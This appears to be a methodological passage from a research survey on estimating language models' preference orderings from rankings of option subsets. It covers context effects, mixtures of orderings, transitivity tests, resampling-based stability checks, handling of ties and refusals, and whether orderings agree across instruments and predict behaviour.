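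For more than two companions, write $n_c$ for the number of answers beside companion c, $p_c$ for the win rate in those answers and p for the overall win rate. The usual statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \sum_c \frac{n_c\,(p_c - p)^2}{p(1-p)}$$

If context has no effect, this statistic should average about one less than the number of companions. Here the expected value is 1 and the observed value is 15.2.

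The 200 rankings in the running example are far too few for this, since on average fewer than two of them show a given pair beside a given companion. Detecting a change from 50% to 60% with 80% power takes nearly 400 answers beside each companion. Even with enough data, testing all 190 pairs against all 18 possible companions would mean 3,420 tests, about 171 of which would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The researcher therefore has to pick a few pairs close enough for a reversal to matter, and companions that might plausibly cause one, such as a slightly worse version of X.

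To estimate the typical size of the effect over many pairs, the researcher has to subtract noise, because random differences between win rates also look like shifts. Rajput and colleagues do this by running every option set twice. If L is the log-odds between two options, they calculate

$$(L_{\text{with}} - L_{\text{without}})^2 - \frac{d_{\text{with}}^2 + d_{\text{without}}^2}{2}$$

where each d is the difference between two runs of the same set. Half the squared difference between two runs estimates the noise in one, so what remains averages out to the squared systematic shift. Individual values can be negative, and only the average over many pairs is informative. For sampled rankings, log-odds become infinite when one option wins every time, so it is easier to apply the same correction to win rates.

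A failed test doesn't show how the other options in a subset affect an option's placement. They may change it directly, or they may affect which of several full orderings the model follows.

### Models that estimate context effects

Instead of testing pairs one at a time, a researcher can fit a utility model with terms for the companions. In Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander's context-dependent model, each option z raises or lowers the score of every other option x by an amount $u_{xz}$. The probability of choosing x from the set S is

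$$P(x \mid S) = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_{z \in S,\, z \neq x} u_{xz}\right)}{\sum_{y \in S} \exp\left(\sum_{z \in S,\, z \neq y} u_{yz}\right)}$$

If each companion has the same effect on every rival, the model reduces to Luce's. The model adds up the effects of different companions, so it can't represent an effect that appears only when Z and W are both present.

Seshadri and colleagues prove that choices from sets of a single size can't determine the values of u. The example with X and Y shows why. Since these two always beat the others, X's win rate over Y is also its chance of first place, and its log-odds are 1.39 when Z is shown and −0.85 when W is shown. Let b be the log-odds when X and Y appear alone. When Z and W are both shown, adding their influences to b gives log-odds of 1.39 − 0.85 − b. If X and Y tie when alone, b is 0 and the model predicts that X wins 63% of the time with both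 Z and W shown. If X beats Y 80% of the time when they are alone, Z has no influence and the prediction is 30%. Both values of b fit the data from subsets of three equally well. Complete data from two set sizes are enough to determine u, as long as at least one size is neither a pair nor the whole pool.

A single ranking may provide choices from sets of several sizes. In *Learning Rich Rankings*, Seshadri, Ragain and Ugander (2023) treat a ranking as a series of choices, as Plackett–Luce does, but let the remaining options influence each choice. A ranking of five options then contains a choice from five, one from four, one from three and one from two. They report that this fits real rankings, from races to ranked-choice elections, much better than existing methods. The assumption that only the remaining options matter is questionable for a language model, because the options it has already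 placed are still in the prompt and in its answer so far. Collecting rankings of three options as well as five would provide two set sizes without relying on that assumption.

The model needs a lot of data because it has m(m − 1) − 1 free parameters for m options. That is 379 for a pool of 20, compared with 19 for Plackett–Luce. The 200 rankings of five contain 800 successive choices, about two per parameter. A smaller version gives each option two short lists of numbers, one for how the other options shown affect it and one for how it affects them. With two numbers in each list, a pool of 20 has at most 76 free parameters. On surveys of how people around San Francisco travel to work and to shops, this version predicted unseen choices better than the full one.

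Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander also use the model to test Luce's condition, by checking whether the companion terms improve the fit more than chance would. In simulations with six options, the test rejected the condition slightly less than 5% of the time when it held and nearly always when it didn't. With 20 options and a few hundred rankings, the standard threshold may be unreliable, so it is safer to simulate answers from the fitted Plackett–Luce model and see how large an improvement arises by chance. A rejection doesn't prove that companions change win rates, because the mixture of orderings in the bus example also breaks Luce's condition. Distinguishing these two explanations requires the direct comparison of win rates.

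When the researcher knows which features might matter, such as a joke's length or topic, a model can describe context effects through those features instead of estimating a separate effect for every pair of options. Tomlinson and Benson (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice*, offer such models, which they describe as easier to train than earlier ones. Researchers can also test the effects statistically. Every ranking of a subset with two or more jokes on the same topic helps estimate the effect of sharing a topic, so a few hundred rankings might be enough.

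## Are contradictory answers noise or a sign of several orderings?

Context effects can't explain every contradiction, because a model that sees only two jokes at a time may still choose A over B, B over C and C over A. The simplest explanation is random error. Suppose the model has the ordering A-B-C but follows it only 60% of the time on each pair. If we ask about each pair once, the answers will form a cycle 24% of the time, almost as often as coin tosses would (25%). With enough answers per pair, these cycles disappear because the majority choice for each pair matches the ordering.

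The model may instead follow different coherent orderings in different conversations. The first example of a majority cycle combined three such orderings, A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. If the model uses them equally often, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in two-thirds of conversations, and collecting more answers won't remove the cycle.

A third possibility is that the model compares options on several criteria. Suppose these three orderings rank the jokes by wordplay, surprise and brevity, and the model always picks the joke that is better on two of the three. It then picks A over B, B over C and C over A, so no conversation follows an ordering. Using several criteria doesn't have to cause cycles, since a model that adds up a total for each option will be consistent. The portfolios in Buchanan and Foster's experiment differed in both return and risk, yet the models' transitivity scores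 ranged from 0.957 to 1.000, where 1 means no cycles.

### What the win rates can rule out

Suppose each option has one score, and the same kind of random noise affects every option independently. The win rates must then satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, the condition under which Borda and Kemeny agree. For three options, if A beats B and B beats C, each at least half of the time, then

$$p_{AC} \ge \max(p_{AB},\, p_{BC})$$

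A mixture of orderings only has to meet the weaker condition from the Kemeny example, that the win rates of A over B, B over C and C over A add up to at most 2. If A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, C can beat A at most 20% of the time.

| Win rate of A over C | One set of scores with equal, independent noise | Mixture of orderings |
|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | possible | possible |
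| 80% to 90% | impossible | possible |
| 50% to 80% | impossible | impossible |
| below 50% (a majority cycle) | impossible | impossible |

The last two rows need another explanation, such as comparison on several criteria. By the same limit, a mixture can produce a cycle only if the three majorities average at most two-thirds.

A violation of strong stochastic transitivity doesn't rule out a single utility scale either. The Thurstone model in *Utility Engineering* gives each outcome its own amount of noise. If A's appeal varies greatly between answers while B's and C's barely vary, A can beat both about 60% of the time even though B almost always beats C. Noise and mixtures of orderings also overlap, since any model that draws a new utility for every option in effect draws a new ordering. A more useful distinction is whether those orderings cluster around one centre or several.

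### Seven models and four tasks

Chawla and colleagues tested whether a single ordering plus noise could explain the choices of seven open-weight models. Each of their four tasks (jokes, moral dilemmas about a runaway car, city populations and half-lives) had 1,225 pairs. They varied the order and labels of the options and used four prompts per task. For jokes, the prompts were two wordings of the question, each with and without an instruction to act as a professional comedian.

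For every three items A, B and C, in order of Borda score, Chawla and colleagues measured how far A's win rate over C fell below the higher of A's win rate over B and B's win rate over C. If A beats B and B beats C 70% of the time, but A beats C only 60% of the time, the shortfall is ten percentage points. They counted the shortfall as zero when A's win rate over C was no lower than the other two, and averaged the shortfalls over all 19,600 triples.

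Sampling error alone produces some shortfall, so they needed a baseline. They fitted a curve that predicts the win rate from the gap between two items' Borda scores, requiring only that it pass through 50% at a gap of zero and never fall as the gap grows. This avoids choosing between the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models. They then used the curve to simulate 1,000 data sets with as many comparisons as the real one. However, Borda gaps only approximate the gaps between underlying scores, and Chawla and colleagues' justification assumes that those scores are close together.

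The real shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated ones for nearly every model and task. In one contradiction, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues then repeated the test separately for each of the eight combinations of prompt and listing order, and the excess over the baseline remained statistically significant in every case. The median excess was 1.1 to 5.8 percentage points for jokes and 2.6 to 9.2 for moral dilemmas, depending on the model. For Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations it was only 0.02 points, so a violation can be statistically significant but too small to matter.

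Fixing the listing order doesn't remove position bias, so a single ordering can still produce a majority cycle. Within each of these tests, the item with the lower number in the data set was either always listed first or always listed second. Suppose items 1, 2 and 3 have Bradley–Terry scores of 0, 0.5 and 1.2, and being listed first adds 1 to an item's score. If the lower-numbered item always comes first, 1 beats 2 in 62% of answers, 2 beats 3 in 57%, and 3 beats 1 in 55%.

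Averaging the two listing orders removes this cycle and restores strong stochastic transitivity. The main test averages them, so this kind of bias can't explain its result, but it also pools four prompts. A cleaner test would use one prompt and average the two orders.

### How many orderings?

Chawla and colleagues next fitted their mixture as several sets of Bradley–Terry scores, adding a chance that the model picks at random. The win rate of i over j is

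$$p_{ij} = \sum_k \pi_k \left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + \frac{1-\alpha_k}{1+e^{-(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})}}\right]$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of comparisons that use set k, $\theta_{ik}$ is item i's score in that set, and $\alpha_k$ is the chance of a random pick. The fit allows up to five sets and favours fewer. Chawla and colleagues summarise the shares as an effective number of orderings:

$$\exp\left(-\sum_k \pi_k \log \pi_k\right)$$

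This is 2 for two equally common orderings and 1.38 for a 90–10 split.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
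| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

The asterisks mark four fits that converged poorly, so their results may be unreliable. These include the fits for two of the five models that appear to have more than one ordering of jokes.

The highest numbers are also uncertain. Chawla and colleagues tested their method on simulated data with one, two, three or five true orderings. They say it works well for up to four, although their main simulations didn't include four. With five, the rarer orderings were harder to recover, and the method worked less well when the orderings were similar. It also failed when most choices were random. It is therefore better to read the four estimates above 4 as "several".

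Eight of the 28 estimates are 1.00, meaning a single fitted ordering, but the transitivity test found violations in those cases too. For example, Gemma 3 12B had one fitted ordering on jokes but a median excess shortfall of 2.8 points. Something other than a mixture of this kind must cause these violations, unless they come from the test's approximation.

To check whether the extra orderings improved prediction, Chawla and colleagues left out all the comparisons for a fifth of the pairs, predicted their win rates from the rest, and repeated this for each fifth. The mixture predicted at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model in most cases. The gains were largest for moral dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and city populations. Chawla and colleagues attribute the small gains to the language models having nearly one ordering, but they estimate that five of the seven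 have several orderings of jokes. The evidence for mixtures is therefore weaker for jokes than for moral dilemmas. The mixture was compared only with single-ordering models, so the gains don't show that it would predict better than a model with several criteria.

Even a real mixture may not reflect competing values. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its fitted orderings and 41st in the most common one, though Denver is the 19th largest US city. Chawla and colleagues describe this as structured confusion. For moral dilemmas, however, they think the orderings represent different values. The human answers split into an ordering that protects children and pregnant women (59%), one that protects doctors and executives (26%) and a third that is harder to describe (15%). Gemma 4 31B had only one ordering, which resembled the first.

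Chawla and colleagues fit the mixture to total wins for each pair, apparently pooled over all four prompts. Some of the orderings may therefore reflect different prompts, such as the one that asks the model to act as a comedian. They acknowledge that they haven't validated the orderings independently, and that noise shared between comparisons could look like a mixture.

Wasson and colleagues tested more directly for a mixture of orderings, and most of their data didn't fit one. Of 60 sets of moral choices, 36 passed their lenient test for a single ordering, eight passed the strict test, and only 13 fitted any mixture of orderings. Their mixture test allows any number of orderings in any proportions, which covers everything Chawla and colleagues' model can produce, so adding more orderings couldn't explain the other 47 sets. But each set presented each pair in only one order, so position bias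 could have caused some of the failures. Reversing that order changed the ranking or the pattern of violations in 26 of 30 cases.

### Evidence that models are coherent

*Utility Engineering* argues for a single utility scale. It tested 23 models on 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. The fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones. The probability of a cycle among three randomly chosen outcomes also fell with model size, to below 1% for the largest models.

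Wang and colleagues found a similar trend in 20 models that had to carry out the task they chose. When the tasks were questions from the website Quora, more capable models had fewer cycles (a correlation of −0.67). Position bias explains part of this, as the correlation was −0.60 without the six models that had a strong bias. For occupational tasks, excluding the seven models with a strong bias left a correlation of only −0.25, too weak to distinguish from zero in a sample of 13. Wang and colleagues prefer the figures that include every model, because they consider cycles incoherent whatever causes them.

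A model can produce fewer cycles without having fewer orderings. Wang and colleagues counted cycles in individual choices, so random error adds to the count. If a model follows one ordering 70% of the time on every pair, single choices among three options form a cycle 21% of the time. If it follows the ordering 90% of the time, that falls to 9%. Wang and colleagues also found that preferences get stronger with capability, which would reduce the number of cycles even if the underlying orderings stayed the same.

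Blumer and colleagues measured inconsistency by the size of the feedback arc set, which here is the Kemeny cost as a percentage of all choices. In an older data set than the one behind their main results, a model compared every pair in both orders under 50 wordings. After a majority vote over the wordings, the best ordering they found contradicted 17% of choices between numbers, 9% between cities and 7% between names. Random choices would give a little under 50%.

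The figure varied much more between individual wordings, from 10% to 28% for names, apart from one outlier, and from 0.2% to a third for numbers. The most consistent answers for numbers came from asking which one the model would "put first". The model may have answered in numerical order, which is coherent but weak evidence of preference. Position bias also affects this measure, because if the first-listed option wins in both orders, any ordering must contradict one of the two choices. If about a third of pairs behaved this way, the 17% for numbers could arise without any cycles.

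High coherence and significant violations can both be real, because these studies measure different things. If A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, but A beats C only 85% of the time, strong stochastic transitivity fails even though all three majorities fit one ordering. With enough answers, a test will detect this shortfall, but counting majority cycles won't. *Utility Engineering* also scores its predictions by which option the model prefers, not by how often, so a fitted utility can predict well even if its win rates are wrong.

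The cycle rate also depends on which options are compared. In a list of 500 very different outcomes, few triples will be close. If 3% of triples were complete toss-ups and the rest never formed cycles, the cycle rate would be 0.75%. A pool of 20 similar jokes could contain many more close triples, so a low cycle rate on world outcomes doesn't show that a model has one ordering of jokes. Chawla and colleagues tested models with at most about 35 billion parameters, so their results may not apply to the largest models.

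### What subset rankings add

A single ranking can't contain a cycle, so each answer will be coherent even if the model has no coherent ordering. The model might rank A above B in one question, B above C in another and C above A in a third.

Repeated rankings of the same three options also cannot test whether the model uses a mixture of orderings, because a mixture of the six possible rankings in the observed proportions always fits the answers perfectly. The test has to compare win rates across different subsets, as the tests for context effects do. If a strong cycle in pairwise choices disappears when the model ranks all three options together, the cause may be comparison on several criteria or another context effect.

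Subset rankings can, however, separate some explanations that pairwise choices can't. Suppose a model ranks four options A-B-C-D in half of conversations and B-A-D-C in the other half. Its pairwise choices then split evenly between A and B and between C and D, and always agree on every other pair. A model with a single ordering that ties A with B and C with D would give the same pairwise results if it broke each tie with a separate coin toss.

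The researcher can distinguish the two explanations by asking for rankings of all four options. The mixture produces only its two orderings, while separate coin tosses also produce A-B-D-C and B-A-C-D, with each of the four orderings appearing a quarter of the time. If each of ten rankings matches one of the mixture's two orderings, separate coin tosses are an unlikely explanation, because they would produce this result in only about one in 1,000 studies. Real answers will contain other errors, so the researcher would need more than ten rankings.

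Random subsets rarely provide this evidence for any particular four options. In 200 rankings of five from a pool of 20, a given four options appear together only 0.2 times on average. The researcher can instead show one subset repeatedly, reshuffling it each time, or fit a mixture of Plackett–Luce models to all the rankings at once. The mixture assumes that the model keeps to one ordering throughout an answer. Even if the rankings fall into groups, this may be because once the model has put A first, it ranks the remaining options in the same answer to fit that choice.

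### What Borda and Kemeny return for a mixture

If one ordering accounts for more than half of the answers, most answers agree with it on every pair, so it is the Kemeny ordering. Borda can return a different ordering. In the earlier example with 60% A-B-C and 40% B-C-A, it returns B-A-C, which the model never gives.

When no ordering has a majority, Kemeny can also return an ordering that the model never gives. Suppose the model follows B-A-C-D, A-C-B-D and A-B-D-C equally often. Borda and Kemeny both return A-B-C-D. This does little harm, because the pooled ordering differs from each of the model's three orderings on only one pair.

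The result is more misleading if the orderings are A-D-B-C, B-D-C-A and C-D-A-B, again in equal shares. D beats each of the others two-thirds of the time, so both Borda and Kemeny put it first. Borda ties the other three options, which also form a majority cycle, so three orderings tie under Kemeny. Each of these agrees with the model's answers on only 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for a random ordering. D may still be a good compromise, but it would be wrong to call it the model's favourite, because it is second in every conversation.

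## How can one tell whether the final ordering is stable and means something?

A researcher who repeated the whole study would almost certainly get a slightly different ordering. At least six things can change it, and the researcher can vary each of them separately:

| What can change the ordering | How to vary it alone |
|---|---|
| Random sampling of the answer | Send the identical prompt again |
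| Listing order | Reshuffle the same subset |
| The subsets drawn | Draw new subsets and keep the wording |
| Wording | Rephrase the question and keep the subsets and listing orders |
| The pool | Add or remove options and collect new answers |
| The pooling rule | Pool the same answers with another rule |

Ordinary subset rankings mix the effects of random sampling, listing order and the subset drawn. A crossed design separates these effects by combining every level of one factor with every level of the others. For example, a researcher could show 25 subsets of five in two listing orders under four wordings and send each prompt twice, for a total of 400 calls. The main rankings are still needed, because 25 subsets leave about 49 of the 190 pairs unseen.

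Any two answers about the same subset have ten pairs in common. Suppose that they place the following shares of those pairs in opposite order:

| Difference between the two prompts | Pairs in opposite order |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Listing order | 34% |
| Wording | 31% |
| Listing order and wording | 35% |

Random sampling alone produces the 30% disagreement. Changing the prompt adds disagreement equal to the average squared change in the model's probability of placing one option above the other. The four points added by changing the listing order therefore correspond to a typical change of 20 percentage points in that probability (0.2² = 0.04), and the one point added by changing the wording corresponds to a typical change of 10.

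Wording could still distort the final ordering more than listing order does. The main study reshuffles every list, so the effects of listing order largely average out, but if it uses only one wording, that wording affects every answer and its effect doesn't average out.

### Why more answers don't correct for the wording

Suppose the researcher wants an option's average Borda score over many reasonable wordings, and that the score varies between wordings with a standard deviation of $\sigma_w$. With W wordings and N rankings in total, the standard error is

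$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{W} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{N}}$$

where $\sigma_r$ describes the variation between rankings under the same wording. More rankings reduce only the second term. In the running example, 200 rankings of five from a pool of 20 give a sampling error of about 0.05. If $\sigma_w$ is 0.06, the errors are:

| Design | Sampling error | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 rankings, one wording | 0.050 | 0.078 |
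| 2,000 rankings, one wording | 0.016 | 0.062 |
| 200 rankings, four wordings | 0.050 | 0.058 |
| 2,000 rankings, four wordings | 0.016 | 0.034 |

With 2,000 rankings under one wording, the researcher would report a margin of error of three points, although the score could easily be ten points from the average over wordings. Spreading 200 rankings over four wordings would estimate that average slightly better.

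Something similar happened when Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, gave Claude Sonnet 4 a questionnaire on psychological well-being. Over 20 runs with the baseline prompt, its total score averaged 170.3, with a 95% margin of about 1.8. Two altered prompts, labelled "Dialogue" and "Cats", raised the average to 202.2 and 198.0. The answers were highly consistent under each version, so repeating a single version would not have revealed the difference. These are questionnaire scores, but rankings could also depend on the prompt in this way.

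### Measuring stability from the collected answers

The simplest check is to split the rankings at random into two halves, pool each half separately and compare the two orderings. With 20 options, a Kendall tau distance of 19 means the orderings differ on 10% of pairs, which is a Kendall correlation of 0.8.

In *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025), Berker, Armstrong and colleagues use this check to choose between pooling rules. They repeatedly split the rankings in half and pick the rule whose two orderings are closest on average. A pair counts as half a disagreement if either ordering ties it, because otherwise a rule that tied every option would look perfectly stable.

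Berker and colleagues tested the idea on simulated data, with 100 rankings of ten items each from a pool of 100. Rules that produced more similar orderings from the two halves of the data also came closer to the true ordering. Kemeny did best when the data followed the Mallows model, and a Plackett–Luce fit did best on Plackett–Luce data. In real reviews of telescope proposals, where each reviewer ranked ten, Borda and Plackett–Luce were about equally consistent. Kemeny was notably less consistent, but each Kemeny search was stopped after 15 minutes, so it may not have found the best orderings.

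They also give less weight to options that appear unevenly in the two halves. Their formula suits options that appear about ten times each. An option that appears 50 times, with 22 in one half and 28 in the other, would get only an eighth of the full weight, so a milder correction or none would be better with that much data.

Each half has only half of the data, so the orderings from the two halves differ more than those from two full studies would. In the running example, two closely matched options with Borda scores 0.10 apart would come out in opposite orders in the two halves about 27% of the time, compared with 14% for two full studies.

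Bootstrapping shows which parts of the ordering are uncertain. The researcher draws 200 rankings with replacement from the 200 collected, pools them, and repeats this 1,000 times or more. An option's rank interval contains the middle 95% of its places across these repeats. If the 20 scores are only 0.02 apart, an option in tenth place will have an interval of roughly fifth to fifteenth.

The same resamples show how often A stays above B. If their scores are 0.55 and 0.50, A will stay above B in about 76% of resamples. This percentage is different from A's win rate against B. If a model places A above B in only 55% of 10,000 answers, A will still win the direct comparison in practically every resample.

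The resampling has to draw whole rankings, because treating the pairwise comparisons within a ranking as independent makes the error bars too narrow. In a subset of five closely matched options, each option is equally likely to take any place, so the share of rivals it beats has a variance of 1/8 per ranking. Four independent comparisons would have a variance of 1/16. Over 50 rankings that include the option, the correct standard error is therefore 0.050, but resampling individual comparisons would give 0.035.

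For subsets of k options, resampling single placements understates the variance by a factor of (k + 1)/3. A nominal 95% interval then contains the true score only about 83% of the time with subsets of five, and about 69% with subsets of ten. If the researcher showed each list forwards and backwards, the resampling should also keep the two answers together.

Yazan's problem was different because each answer covered only one pair. Yazan estimated uncertainty by resampling the pairs, reasoning that an attribute's score depends on which rivals it happens to face. But every attribute faced all 31 rivals. If an attribute always beat 16 of them and lost to the other 15, its score for this pool would be exact, yet resampling pairs would give it a margin of error of about 18 points. That margin is appropriate only if the 32 attributes are a sample from a larger pool.

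### When to report ties or a partial order

If two neighbouring options often swap places under resampling, the researcher shouldn't report one as preferred to the other. *Selective Preference Aggregation* (Kadekodi, McTavish and Ustun, 2025) sorts options into tiers and makes no claim about the order within a tier. A parameter τ, always below one half, limits the share of people whose preferences any comparison between tiers may contradict. For a single model, τ would limit the share of the model's answers that a comparison may contradict.

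The algorithm draws an arrow from i to j if the share of people who rank i at least as high as j is greater than τ. Two options go in the same tier if each can be reached from the other by following arrows, and the arrows between tiers determine their order. In the first example, the four answers disagreed only about the order of A and B. With τ = 0, and comparing each pair using only the answers that contain both options, A and B are in the first tier, D is in the second, and C is in the third.

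However, the published method treats a missing comparison as indifference, so that no missing answer could overturn its claims. In the example, each pair is missing from two of the four answers. The method therefore draws arrows in both directions between every two options, and all four share one tier. The same happens whenever no pair appears in more than half of the answers. With a pool of 20, subsets would need at least 15 options for an average pair to pass that threshold. Kadekodi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can collapse into a single tier when data are sparse.

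For small random subsets, the researcher can instead calculate each share from the answers that contain both options, but that guarantee no longer holds. Alternatively, the researcher can draw an arrow from i to j unless j stays above i in at least 95% of resamples. The tiers then show which parts of the ordering the data supports, whereas τ concerns how often the model's own answers contradict the ordering.

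Tiers can hide clear preferences. In the earlier example, where 60% of rankings are A-B-C and 40% are B-C-A, B always beats C. But for any τ below 0.4, arrows run both ways between A and each of the others, which puts all three in one tier. A partial order that isn't limited to tiers could keep B above C without ranking A against either.

Kadekodi and colleagues tested their method on five sets of human preferences. When they dropped or flipped 10% of the preferences, none of the comparisons between tiers reversed. Borda reversed up to 4.8% of its comparisons on average when they dropped preferences. Part of this advantage comes from ranking fewer pairs. With τ = 0, three of the five data sets produced a single tier, which has no comparisons to reverse. In a survey of 5,000 people about ten kinds of sushi, the method gave a complete order only at τ = 0.48, which allows one kind to rank above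 another even if nearly half of the respondents disagree.

### Indifference and refusals

A model will give a full ranking in response to a prompt that requires one, even if it has no preference among the items. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives in 11 countries. GPT-4o favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but chose "No preference" for every pair on a five-point scale that included it.

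The forced ordering could still be meaningful. GPT-4o may have learned to say that all lives have equal value and yet consistently favor some countries when it has to choose. But a report that gives only the forced ordering would leave out that the model preferred not to rank the countries.

*Mind the Gap* let 24 models answer "Equal preference" or "Depends" when comparing values. These made up 48% to 100% of answers, depending on the model. Leaving them out brought the ordering closer to the one from forced choices in concrete dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation between the two orderings rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When the models could also give neutral answers to the dilemmas, many correlations fell to near zero or below, because few decisive choices remained.

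The prompt for subset rankings can allow ties. Counting a tie as half a win for each option is safer than discarding it. If the model ties A and B in 90% of answers and puts A first in the rest, A's win rate is 100% when ties are discarded and 55% when they count as half-wins.

The researcher can also test an apparent tie by making one option slightly worse. In an example from *Utility Engineering*, GPT-4o always answered "A" to a choice involving a car, but consistently chose the car when the other option offered a smaller amount. We would expect this if GPT-4o valued the original options almost equally.

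Refusals may depend on the options too. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), five models more often refused to give donation advice about entities they preferred less. The correlations between preference and refusal ranged from 0.57 to 0.83. Retrying until the model complies produces complete rankings but hides this pattern unless the researcher records the failed attempts.

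### Does the ordering hold up under other framings?

Even a perfectly stable ordering may not measure preference. If a model ranked every subset alphabetically, the resulting ordering would pass every resampling and shuffling test. To check whether an ordering reflects preference, the researcher has to compare it with something outside the original procedure, such as the model's behaviour or its answers to a different kind of question.

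Yazan varied three features of the question about a future update:

- whether improving one attribute was free or reduced the other
- whether the update was for the model itself or another assistant
- whether the model or its developers should choose

Yazan tested four models on all eight combinations, with every pair in both orders, and collected 31,744 responses. Yazan then changed one feature at a time from the baseline and compared the win rates. Of 384 comparisons, 26 showed a significant shift after correction for multiple testing, and Yazan concludes that the ordering is largely robust.

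Changing who receives the update caused 16 of the 26 shifts. For example, Gemma4-31B's win rate for satisfaction with what it is rose from 8.1% to 41.9% when the update was for another assistant. A model can coherently prefer different qualities for itself and for others, so such a shift isn't necessarily a sign of instability. Asking who should choose caused only three shifts.

The other 358 comparisons may include real shifts that were too small for the test to detect, since the smallest significant shift that Yazan describes is 11.3 points. Nearly half of the decisive pairs for Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B also flipped when the options swapped places. Yazan scored these pairs as ties, which pulls win rates towards 50% and can make real shifts look smaller.

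### Does it hold up under other measuring instruments?

Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, compared much more varied ways of asking. The study tested every combination of 15 outcomes, eight models and five instruments, five times each. The outcomes concerned the models themselves, such as shutdown or losing memory between conversations. The model chose between two outcomes in one instrument, predicted its own choice in another, and gave an exchange rate between outcomes in a third. In the other two, it was offered points with a growing downside, and Hung recorded when it stopped accepting them. The downside was described in numbers in one and in words in the other.

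Three models gave too few usable answers for the main analysis. One was Claude Opus 4.8, which refused 18.4% of questions and answered zero to every scored exchange-rate question. For the other five models, Hung estimates that 87.6% of the difference between models' preferences changes with the instrument used to measure them. In 200 simulated studies with no instrument effect, this estimate averaged 27.8% and never exceeded 44.2%.

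The 87.6% leaves out the preferences that all the models share. A researcher studying one model would want to include them, since a dislike of shutdown is still that model's preference if every other model has it too. Hung's variance components make this possible. The stable part of an ordering then consists of the differences between outcomes that all models share (0.188) and those specific to one model (0.028). The instrument changes the shared part by 0.312 and the specific part by 0.196, and the variance between repeats is 0.328. With five repeats per instrument, the expected correlation between two instruments' scores for one model is

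$$\frac{0.188+0.028}{0.188+0.028+0.312+0.196+0.328/5} \approx 0.27$$

This is higher than the 0.10 for the model-specific part alone, but still low. About 70% of the systematic variation depends on the instrument.

Agreement was high only between similar instruments. Average scores from choices and predicted choices correlated at 0.99, and scores from the two point-collecting tasks correlated at 0.86. But the choices correlated with the point-collecting tasks at only 0.01 and −0.29. Hung can't rule out that a sign error caused the negative correlation, but the 87.6% estimate stayed between 81% and 93% when any one instrument was left out.

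These instruments may not all measure the same thing. How long a model keeps collecting points depends on both how much it values points and how much it dislikes what it must accept to get them. So the models may have preferences despite the low correlations, but an ordering from one instrument may not predict the ordering from another. Four wordings of the same ranking prompt are more like Hung's similar instruments, so agreement between them is a weak test.

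Adding instruments would also improve reliability more than repeating questions. Hung's reliability coefficient for the model-specific part was 0.35 with five instruments and five repeats. Doubling the repeats would raise it to 0.38, and doubling the instruments to 0.52.

### Does it predict behaviour?

Slama and colleagues provide some of the most direct evidence on ranking lists by preference. They asked five unnamed frontier models to choose between all 2,556 pairs of 72 entities, five times each. The models also ranked a fixed list of 36 of these entities, again five times. The orderings from the two methods had Spearman correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

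That is strong agreement, but it doesn't show that all 36 positions are stable. Two rankings would still correlate at about 0.94 if each quarter of the list contained the same nine entities in both, but in random order.

As a control, Slama and colleagues also asked the models to rank the entities alphabetically. The models did this almost perfectly, and the alphabetical orderings were unrelated to the preference orderings. The models could therefore handle lists of that length and weren't just alphabetizing the names when asked for preferences.

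They then tested whether the preferences predicted behaviour in separate conversations:

| Behaviour | Result |
|---|---|
| Advice on which of two entities to donate to | Correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Dividing $100,000 among 36 entities | Correlations of 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Accuracy on reading questions, with a donation for correct answers | Higher for preferred entities in two models, lower in one, no clear relation in two |
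| Success on longer tasks with tools | No significant difference |

The donation results show that the ordering predicts more than the model's answers to the original question. But recommending a charity is similar to saying which one the model prefers, so both answers could come from the same judgement of merit. For reading questions, the gap between the most and least preferred entities was less than one percentage point, even for the model with the strongest positive correlation. The tests with tools used only ten entities per model, so they could have missed small effects.

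A preference ordering may therefore predict advice without predicting how hard a model works. To claim that an ordering of tasks affects performance, a researcher has to measure performance on those tasks.

### What to report

- The pool, subset size, number of rankings, method of drawing subsets and pooling rule.
- The model version, sampling and reasoning settings, exact wordings, and how the study randomised listing order and labels.
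- The numbers of ties, refusals, unreadable answers and retries, broken down by option where possible.
- The distance between random halves, and rank intervals from resampling whole rankings.
- How often each pair of neighbours keeps its order in the resamples, with tiers where the order is uncertain.
- The ordering under each wording, as well as the pooled one.
- The result of a control ranking, and of at least one different instrument or behavioural test.
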